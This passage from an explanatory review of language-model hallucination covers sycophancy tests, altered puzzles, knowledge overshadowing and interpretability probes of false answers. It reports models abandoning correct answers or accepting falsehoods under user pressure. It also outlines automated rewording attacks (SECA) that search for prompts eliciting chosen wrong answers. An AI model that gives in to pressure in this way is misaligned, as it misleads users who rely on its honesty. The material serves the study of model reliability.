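| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

When challenged, every system lost more right answers than it fixed wrong ones, although right answers weren't necessarily more likely to change. DeepSeek V3 abandoned 20% of its right answers and fixed 38% of its wrong ones, but its score fell because it had started with more than four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Challenging a model may well help if the user does it only when they have reason to think an answer is wrong, but challenging every answer will usually make the answers worse.

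Some of these changes may not be due to pressure. In a study described in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Studies of sycophancy therefore need a control in which researchers repeat the question without challenging the first answer. Otherwise, they will count ordinary inconsistency as giving in.

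### Pressure on newer models

Most of the models above are at least one generation old. Newer tests show that the problem persists and that models vary a lot, but they use different questions, so they can't show exactly how much has changed.

The largest study comes from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). Researchers had five chatbots write true and false statements about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels, check the statements, and then respond again after a nudge from the user. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the study involved more than 40,000 questions. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after a subtle nudge. Claude resisted best, and ChatGPT and Grok fell in between.

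Each model had written the statements itself and had a chance to check them, so it seems to have known which were false. This is less certain than in the drug experiment, because a model can label a detail of an obscure novel false without knowing what the novel contains. One of the researchers says in Stuff (2026) that it isn't clear why some systems resist falsehoods better than others. The group now plans to test scientific and health claims, where the right answer may be uncertain.

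Models did much better on familiar vaccine myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven of these. All three rejected every myth, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. The odds calculation would predict this, because the models were probably very confident from the start that the myths were false. They might not do as well on a new or little-known rumour.

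A model that never changed its answer wouldn't be ideal either, since users are sometimes right. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied how models respond when users try to correct them on maths questions, some of which have no solution. The models differed sharply in how readily they accepted the corrections. A test that rewards only resistance would favour the models that accept the fewest, so a good test should include corrections that the model ought to accept.

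### Wording found by automated search

An automated search looks for wording that makes a model fail while the question still means the same. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, short for "Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks", apply this to multiple-choice questions. The search works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers choose one of the wrong answers as the target.
2. A second language model suggests several rewordings of the question.
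3. A checker discards any rewording that is incoherent, changes the meaning, or adds or omits information.
4. The program measures how probable the target answer is under each remaining version, keeps the best ones, and repeats the process.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial systems whose internal numbers are secret. The measure of success is ASR@30, which by the usual convention counts an attack on a question as successful if at least one of 30 tries produces the error. With the original wording, this rate was below 10% for most subjects. *SECA* reports that the search raised it by at least 20% on most of them.

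The exceptions were a few subjects that depend mostly on recalling facts, such as law and machine learning. Questions that required reasoning were more vulnerable. If a lack of training text were the main cause, questions that required recall should have been more vulnerable instead. Many of the errors may therefore be failures of inference, which some definitions of hallucination exclude.

*The Illusionist's Prompt* automatically rewrites questions with subtle changes of style while keeping the user's intent and meaning. The Fudan University researchers report that the rewritten questions caused factual errors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 even when they applied any of five techniques meant to improve accuracy. Prompts built this way also often worked on several models, which suggests that the models share the weakness.

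An attack that rewords a question without changing its meaning may succeed partly by making the question harder to read. *SECA* reduces this problem by requiring the new wording to be coherent, but a coherent sentence can still be awkward. *SECA* also uses a language model to check that the meaning stays the same, and that model can miss a small change.

A 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, adapts the search to questions without answer options. In one version, another language model scores each reply for hallucination, and the search keeps the rewording with the highest score. Removing the answer options makes the test more like normal use, but the scoring adds a new source of error, because the search will also find replies that the scoring model wrongly marks as hallucinations. People therefore need to check the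 successful cases.

### What a worst case says about ordinary use

A search for rewordings that cause false answers can succeed often even if such rewordings are rare. Suppose 2% of the possible rewordings of a question lead to a false answer. A program that tries 100 at random will find at least one that does 87% of the time, but a user who types a single version will get a false answer only 2% of the time. A search that learns from each attempt, as *SECA* does, will succeed even more often.

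Using 30 tries has a similar effect. If every question were equally vulnerable and each try independent, a success rate of 30% over 30 tries would mean a failure rate of about 1.2% per try. At the other extreme, 30% of the questions might fail every time and the rest never. The success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but a user who asks one of the questions at random, once, would have about a 1.2% chance of seeing a failure in the first case and a 30% chance in the second.

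So a search can't measure how often models hallucinate in everyday use, but it does show that a model that answers one version of a question correctly may get another wrong. Ordinary rewording can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Watson and colleagues weren't looking for harmful paraphrases, yet for more than a fifth of their questions, GPT-4o answered some paraphrases correctly and others wrongly. Chance probably accounts for part of that variation.

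Some users may also search for a false answer without intending to, by rephrasing a question until the model gives the answer they want. A lawyer looking for a case that supports a weak argument has a strong incentive to do this. If the model gives a false answer to 5% of the versions, the lawyer has about a 40% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts, and will keep that answer.

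## Familiar puzzles and stereotypes with a changed detail

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate, saying the boy is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people miss this because they picture surgeons as men.

In 2025, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues gave several commercial models a version of the riddle that removes the puzzle by stating that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study.

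The likely cause of this error is the riddle's famous solution, which probably appears alongside the riddle almost everywhere online. A lack of training text can't explain the error, because the prompt contains the answer. Nor can the stereotype about surgeons, since it would push a model towards the father, who is the right answer here.

Soffer and colleagues also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding a refusal, although there was none. The hospital's announcement gives no error rates.

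### Original and altered problems side by side

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems. Each pair has a simple problem, usually a classic puzzle, and a slightly changed version that needs a completely different solution. In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

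Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also said that the problems contained no mistakes and that the model should take the wording literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
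| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

Across all the models tested, accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly on the originals but not on the altered versions. GPT-4.5 had the same trouble with familiar pictures, answering 91% of a set of image questions correctly but only 18% after the question or the image was changed.

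A model might treat the changed word as a typo and answer the original question. The instruction to read literally tests this, and it reduced the average gap only from 52 points to 47. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

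Some of the gap arises because Yan and colleagues picked original problems that leading models could already solve, which raises the scores on the originals. They also included 32 altered text problems with no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable cases. But even if it got all 32 wrong, its score on the other 126 altered problems would be only about 28%, so the unsolvable ones explain little of the drop.

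### Whether the altered question is fair

A small change can make a question ambiguous. In the Chinese version of the altered car problem, the two cars clearly drive away from each other. Yan and colleagues translate this into English as cars that "travel in the opposite directions", and report that o1 fails this version too. But cars driving towards each other also travel in opposite directions, so the usual answer of 2.3 hours fits the English wording. The surgeon riddle is also ambiguous if the boy still arrives with his father. A model could answer that he has two fathers, which is more complicated than necessary but doesn't contradict the text.

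Altering a puzzle can also make it harder, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeated the old solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) avoids this problem by making riddles easier, changing a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still mentions a horse named Friday is very likely recalling the original riddle. People also answer both versions, which can show whether the altered wording is itself confusing.

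*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) simplifies grading by offering two answers, which leaves less room for dispute than a free explanation. In an old riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In one of the paper's versions, the dog crosses on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the model must choose whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The heat rules out the familiar answer. However, a model that guesses will be right half the time.

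### Likely answers and common tasks

Training text can lead a model to the wrong answer even when a puzzle isn't famous. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would be more accurate when the task, the correct answer or the text in the prompt is more probable as ordinary writing. They tested this on tasks with fixed rules, where probability should make no difference. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

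| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translate into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The correct answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The text in the prompt | Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, a popular way to hide text online, is more than 100 times as common there as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

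GPT-4 could evidently decode a shift cipher, and the rare version requires no extra facts, only a different shift number. When it couldn't apply the rule, it wrote a fluent sentence that had little to do with the input. In another example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in ordinary text than 29.

These results involve both conditions, since the training text has few examples of the rare shift and plenty of text that makes the wrong sentence or number seem likely. The effect of the correct answer's probability is the cleaner evidence for the influence of common text, because the rule stays the same while the sentence changes.

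### Which failures have gone

The gap between common and rare tasks shrank sharply within a year or so. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, a rare task that earlier models had handled much worse.

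The model's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. On some rare tasks it was as accurate as on the common ones but used many more tokens, so tasks with equal scores can still differ in difficulty.

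*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that earlier GPT models made the kind of quick, intuitive mistakes that people make, but that these mistakes disappeared in ChatGPT. Dasu and colleagues found that altered versions of classic programming problems caused few hallucinations.

It is less clear how current models handle altered riddles. Yan and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, and leading models have since improved so much at reasoning that they may not show the same 60-point drop. However, *The Carwash Test, Part II* by chorrocks reports that most models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, still failed a simple reasoning question in 2026. The first edition of that test had only 20 runs across nine systems, so it is weak evidence for any particular failure rate.

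### When one fact outnumbers another

Tests of altered puzzles on commercial models can't show how famous the original has to be to cause errors, because nobody controls how often it appears in the training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models on text they had written. They use "overshadowing" to mean that a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares some of its wording.

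In one of their tasks, the training text places five different events in Dubai and one in Istanbul. If a user then asks about the Istanbul event and the model answers Dubai, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1. They also needed to allow for models that had not learned the common fact properly in the first place, so they divided one rate by another:

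relative hallucination rate = share of rare-fact questions that get the common answer ÷ share of common-fact questions answered correctly

If a model answers 90% of the Dubai questions correctly and answers "Dubai" to 45% of the Istanbul questions, the relative rate is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues found that the rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

R = α × log(P/P₀)

Here P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Multiplying P by a given factor therefore adds the same number of points to R each time. If going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds 20 points, going from 10:1 to 50:1 adds another 20. R can't keep rising this way forever, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

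This agrees fairly well with the odds calculation from the theory. With a clue worth 50 to 1, a model would give the common answer 4% of the time at a ratio of 2:1, 17% at 10:1, 50% at 50:1 and 67% at 100:1. These figures form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, and the curve is almost straight in the middle.

The rare statement appears once in each set while the number of common statements grows, so a lack of text about the rare fact can't explain why errors increase. This supports the claim that the added common statements cause the increase. Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing can also affect facts that aren't rare, but this experiment doesn't show that happening to a fact that the training text repeats many times.

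They then used the relationship to predict error rates in models trained further on invented facts in ordinary English, such as the places and dates of events. The predictions were off by an average of 8% in relative terms, so if the true rate were 50%, a typical prediction would be about 46% or 54%.

Errors also increased when the changed detail made up a smaller part of the prompt. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat is put in a box alive and usually has a 50% chance of being found alive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the cat was dead from the start, GPT-4o correctly put the chance at 0%. When they listed the dead cat among the box's other contents in a longer description, it answered 50%. One example doesn't show that commercial models generally behave this way, but users can easily avoid the problem by stating the unusual detail prominently.

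In these experiments, common facts overshadowed rare ones more in larger models. This may not hold for commercial systems, since the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, models that did better on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones (correlation 0.72).

### Counts from real training text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo, whose training text is public. They asked it for people who fit two descriptions, then counted how often the training text mentioned the dominant combination and the requested one. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo gave a list that included a football player and a woman. The text mentioned the dominant combination 112,177 times and the requested one 5,124 times, a ratio of about 22 to 1. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity,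 OLMo named Einstein, though the ratio was only about 1.6 to 1.

Their request for female AI scientists is a less convincing example. OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li but also named two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The counts were 431 to 0, so a lack of text might explain the error as well as overshadowing does. The zero count also misses relevant text, because the model must have learned about Li from text that described her in other words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't precisely measure how often facts appear in ordinary text, and they report a handful of requests rather than an error rate.

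### Recovering the changed detail

In some of these cases, the changed detail shifts the model's probabilities, but too weakly to change its answer. Zhang and colleagues use this shift to correct errors in MemoTrap, a test that includes proverbs with a new ending. For example, the model might have to complete "Actions speak louder than" so that the quote ends in "thoughts". Llama 2 7B got 28.8% of these proverbs right.

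Their correction hides the unusual word from the model and checks how the probability of each possible answer changes. It then favours answers that the hidden word had made more likely:

score = log(probability with the full prompt) − log(probability with the word hidden)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives "words" a probability of 70% with the full prompt and 95% with "thoughts" hidden. It gives "thoughts" 20% and 1%. The score divides the first probability by the second, which gives about 0.74 for "words" and 20 for "thoughts", so the method chooses "thoughts" even though it was less probable with the full prompt. This method raised accuracy on the proverbs from 28.8% to 41.9%. It caused small losses on some general tests and small gains on others.

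The correction left 58% of the errors in place. It added no knowledge to the model, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer correctly in the cases the correction fixed.

Asking repeatedly didn't help, as one would expect if a dominant association causes the error. Choosing the most consistent of several answers slightly lowered accuracy on the proverbs, to 27.6%. Yan and colleagues likewise found that accuracy remained much lower on altered problems than on the originals, even when one right answer in five attempts counted as a pass.

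### Fame and association

The evidence is mixed for a simple version of this account, in which models choose the most famous candidate. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right answer or to appear more often alongside the subject of the question. But if each comparison were an independent coin toss, 75% of wrong answers would meet at least one of those conditions. A model may also produce a common name when it has learned nothing about the subject, so the pattern doesn't prove that the common answer displaced something the model had learned.

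*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models chose between two scientists. Models hallucinated less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, with fame scored by the length, views and external links of each scientist's page. This is plausibly because models know more about famous scientists, including what they are known for, and can therefore rule them out. Fame may mislead a model only when the famous answer is also strongly linked to the wording of the question, as the mother is in the surgeon riddle.

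*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on the model's associations with a subject from those that don't. The table shows its results for Llama 3 8B, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Reply | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Hallucination based on an association | 1% | 14% |
| Other hallucination | 94% | 34% |

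Hallucinations of all kinds fell from 95% of replies to 48% as subjects became more popular. Associations accounted for about 1% of the hallucinations on obscure subjects and 29% of those on popular ones. Plentiful training text made this model more accurate overall, so a user who relies on it only for well-known subjects avoids most of the invented answers. A larger share of the remaining errors have some connection to the subject.

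### Popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are a simpler case, because the question is unaltered and the common answer is false. "TruthfulQA: Measuring how models mimic human falsehoods" (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind. For example, text repeating that people use only 10% of their brains could lead a model to say the same.

In the 2026 study by Sadi and colleagues, five openly available models still got 45.3% of their attempted answers to clearly worded TruthfulQA questions wrong, compared with 18.4% for quiz questions from TriviaQA. The two sets contain only 34 and 59 questions and differ in subject and style, so misconceptions may not account for the whole difference.

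Public tests also become harder to interpret as they age. Newer models may have seen the questions and answers in training, so they could score well without being any less likely to repeat other misconceptions. Training text also changes, and the correction of a myth may become the common answer, as with familiar vaccine myths. A misconception that nobody has corrected would be a better test, but it is harder to find.

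### Stereotypes about people

Sadi and colleagues tested social stereotypes by having the same five models fill a gap in sentences such as "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired." They wrote 60 sentences for each of four occupations and recorded the first pronoun in each reply. The models used "she" 117 times and "he" once for nurses, "he" 73 times and "she" once for engineers, and "he" 51 times and "she" seven times for doctors. The pronouns for teachers were almost evenly split.

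Most replies (74.2%) used "they" or no pronoun, but the models differed greatly. Gemma 4 31B used "he" or "she" in 1.2% of its replies and gpt-oss-120b in 61.3%, so gpt-oss-120b alone produced nearly half of the gendered pronouns. Sadi and colleagues conclude that a model that defaults to "they" still has the association but does not show it. They may be right, but Gemma 4 31B gave only three gendered replies, too few to show what it would do if it had to choose between "he" and "she".

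The settings probably exaggerated the imbalance because the models always picked the most probable word, so a mild preference could decide every reply. If a model favored "she" over "he" for a nurse by 70% to 30%, it would write "she" every time it used a gendered pronoun, not 70% of the time. The counts therefore show the direction of the association better than its strength.

None of these replies is false, because the sentence doesn't say whether the nurse is a man or a woman. A stereotype produces an error only when the text contains evidence against it. If the engineer is the one who had not finished the bridge drawings, taking "she" to mean the nurse is a misreading. An explanation that English grammar requires this reading would add a false claim about grammar.

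The probe also can't show whether stereotypes are weaker than famous puzzles, as the odds calculation suggests they should be, because its sentences contain no contrary detail for the model to overlook. Measuring that would require pairs of sentences in which the same clue agrees with the stereotype in one and contradicts it in the other.

### Who seems to be asking

Stereotypes can also concern the user. Sadi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found that models do worse for people who appear less educated or less proficient in English. A lack of training text about the subject doesn't easily explain this, because the facts needed for an answer are the same whoever asks. Wording could contribute, though, if less fluent questions are harder to understand.

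Sadi and colleagues asked models 50 medical questions with and without an introduction that identified the user as a patient, physician or researcher. Each of the three introductions made answers about 40% longer, increasing them from 188 words to around 260. Patients and physicians got answers of similar length, so length depended more on whether the prompt gave an identity than on the user's apparent expertise.

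Sadi and colleagues did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate. A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one false claim, even if each claim is just as reliable.

### Hallucination, reasoning failure or bias

The same reply can belong in more than one category. If a model calls the surgeon the boy's mother, its reply contradicts the prompt and is therefore a hallucination under the definition in *HalluLens*. Farquhar and colleagues would be more likely to class it as a systematic reasoning failure, because it isn't arbitrary. The transfusion case fits the *HalluLens* definition particularly well, since the model's advice depends on a refusal that, according to the prompt, never happened.

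The right remedy depends on whether these errors are failures of recall or failures of reading or reasoning. Search should help with failures of recall, but a search for the surgeon riddle will mostly find the original with its usual answer. If the errors come from reading or reasoning, it is better to train models to give more weight to unusual details, and the improvement on rare tasks suggests that such training can work. In that case, altered puzzles also should not count as evidence of how much a model knows.

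Bias has to be measured separately from hallucination, across many replies, because a single "she" for a nurse is not a factual error. A model can have a hallucination rate of zero and still treat nearly every nurse as a woman. Using "they" removes this pattern from the wording, but the model must still interpret the clues correctly when a user asks which of two people a sentence refers to.

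## What measurements inside the model show

When a model gives a false answer, its internal activity may show whether it had learned the right one.

### How researchers read a model's activity

A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. These numbers mean little individually. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because one neuron (a unit that computes a single number) can take part in many unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns that span many neurons and have a recognisable meaning, such as "sport" or "unfamiliar name".

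A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that finds candidate features. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the model's activity as a weighted sum of a few of them:

activity ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + … + constant

The tool represents the model's internal activity as a sum of patterns, and its training penalises both inaccuracy and the number of patterns used. Researchers read the texts that activate a pattern and give it a label. The label is an interpretation, so a pattern labelled "unfamiliar name" might respond to something else those texts have in common.

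Researchers can test what a feature does by adding more of its pattern to the model's activity, called steering, or by removing the pattern. A simpler tool is a probe, a classifier that learns to predict something from the model's internal activity, such as whether an answer is wrong. Probes show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. They are usually scored by AUROC. For a probe that detects wrong answers, this is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

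### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they calculated a score:

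separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that responds to 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05). For features that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for, say, films.

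The chosen feature for unknown names responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and to altered famous names such as "Michael Joordan" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". The feature for known names responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training text ended, the unknown-name feature was active more often and the known-name feature less often, which is consistent with their labels.

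The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

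The autoencoders learned their patterns from the base model, before chat training, yet the patterns changed the chat model's refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have used a distinction that already existed after pretraining.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature also weakened a later step that normally copies facts about the named person or thing to the position where the model writes its answer. So the feature may interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

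These results fit the idea that models invent answers about subjects that rarely appear in their training text, but Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the model's accuracy, not by how often they occurred in training. Repeating the study on a model with public training text, such as OLMo, could show whether the unknown-name feature is stronger for names that appear in fewer documents.

They also found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier Gemma model. In ordinary text, the feature was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model had answered all the questions in this comparison, so an internal sign of uncertainty can be present without leading to a refusal.

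### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features activate or suppress one another as the model predicts the next word.

The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it had no definite record of him. The chat format itself activated a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer", so declining appears to be the default. The unfamiliar name activated further features that made a refusal more likely.

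In the Michael Jordan prompt, features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the refusal. Artificially activating these features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The same mechanism can explain an invented reference. A user asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

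1. The chat format favoured a refusal by default.
2. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though less strongly than Jordan's had.
3. Those features suppressed the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, so the model began an answer.
4. It then gave a plausible title from his field, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write.

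When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Activating the "known" features in that prompt made the model invent one.

A familiar name can therefore make a question riskier if the model hasn't learned the requested fact. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer predicts accuracy better than the number that mention only one. The training text may also have contributed to the Karpathy error, since the model may have seen little about his papers, while the title it chose was famous. The tracing doesn't show whether the model had learned the title of a real Karpathy paper.

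Some results didn't fit the account. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Neurons that accompany false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones. They asked each model every question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two groups using each neuron's contribution to the answer, with a penalty that made it ignore most neurons. The trained probe used fewer than one in 1,000 neurons.

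The table shows how often these neurons correctly classified new answers. Half the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
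| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Gao and colleagues describe the signal as robust, but for Llama 3.1 8B it predicted hallucinations about invented things worse than guessing would. The high scores on invented things may be partly due to an easier task. No question about an invented medicine has a true answer, so the faithful replies must have been refusals or denials, which are worded very differently from an answer. For Mistral 7B, even predictions from randomly chosen neurons were right 80.9% of the time.

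The neurons can't show how the training text led to an error. A model might always get a question wrong because it never learned the answer or because it learned a common misconception instead, and the probe did not distinguish between the two.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from zero to three. More activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in when a user expressed doubt and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request even when that means saying something false. This would link accepting false premises to giving in to pressure from the user, and it fits the scoring argument that training rewards attempting an answer.

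Compliance rose modestly, by an average of about 3.0 for each unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If these are percentage points, as the paper's charts suggest, tripling the neurons' normal activity would add about five or six points. Gemma 3 4B, however, gave in to the user more often at first and then less often as scaling increased.

The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, and chat training had changed them less than it had changed most other neurons. This supports the theory that hallucination starts in pretraining.

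### A second look at the neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative, MedGemma 4B. Probes again predicted false answers, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons the researchers examined in Gemma closely tracked others that the probe had left out, and resampling the training data changed which neurons the probe selected. This means many different sets of neurons could have served as "hallucination neurons".

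Switching the chosen neurons off had a small effect on accuracy:

| Model and questions | Normal | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues read the drop in accuracy as confirming that the neurons influence the answers. But if these neurons caused hallucinations, one might expect accuracy to rise without them. The models may have declined to answer more often, which the grading counted as wrong. Or the chosen set may have included neurons associated with right answers, because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron the probe used, while Gao and colleagues intervened only on those that predicted hallucination. For Gemma, changing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large, so the effect specific to the chosen neurons was only about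 one percentage point.

### Vague questions compared with invented names

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared vague questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. For each kind, they built 64 pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair, the first prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the second asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. They averaged the model's activity for each side of the pairs and subtracted one average from the other to get an "abstention direction".

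Adding this direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more on vague questions and invented subjects, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no effect. Directions from one kind of prompt also changed abstention on the others, which suggests that the model uses partly the same mechanism to decline all three.

Even with a shared mechanism for declining, the model may detect a missing referent differently from an invented name. The direction for requests such as help with picking a lock overlaps with the others too, although these requests are neither vague nor unfamiliar. Adding any of the directions also made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

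The pairs for vague questions aren't perfectly matched either. One pair is the question "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" with and without the year. Removing the year makes it unclear which film is meant, but it also removes the answer from the question.

A familiarity signal explains how models respond to invented subjects much better than it explains how they respond to vague questions. In "Who played Annie?", the name is famous but could refer to several films. By Anthropic's account, a familiar name should help suppress the refusal, which might be one reason models so rarely ask what the user means. None of these experiments tested that link directly.

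### Why false premises are harder to detect

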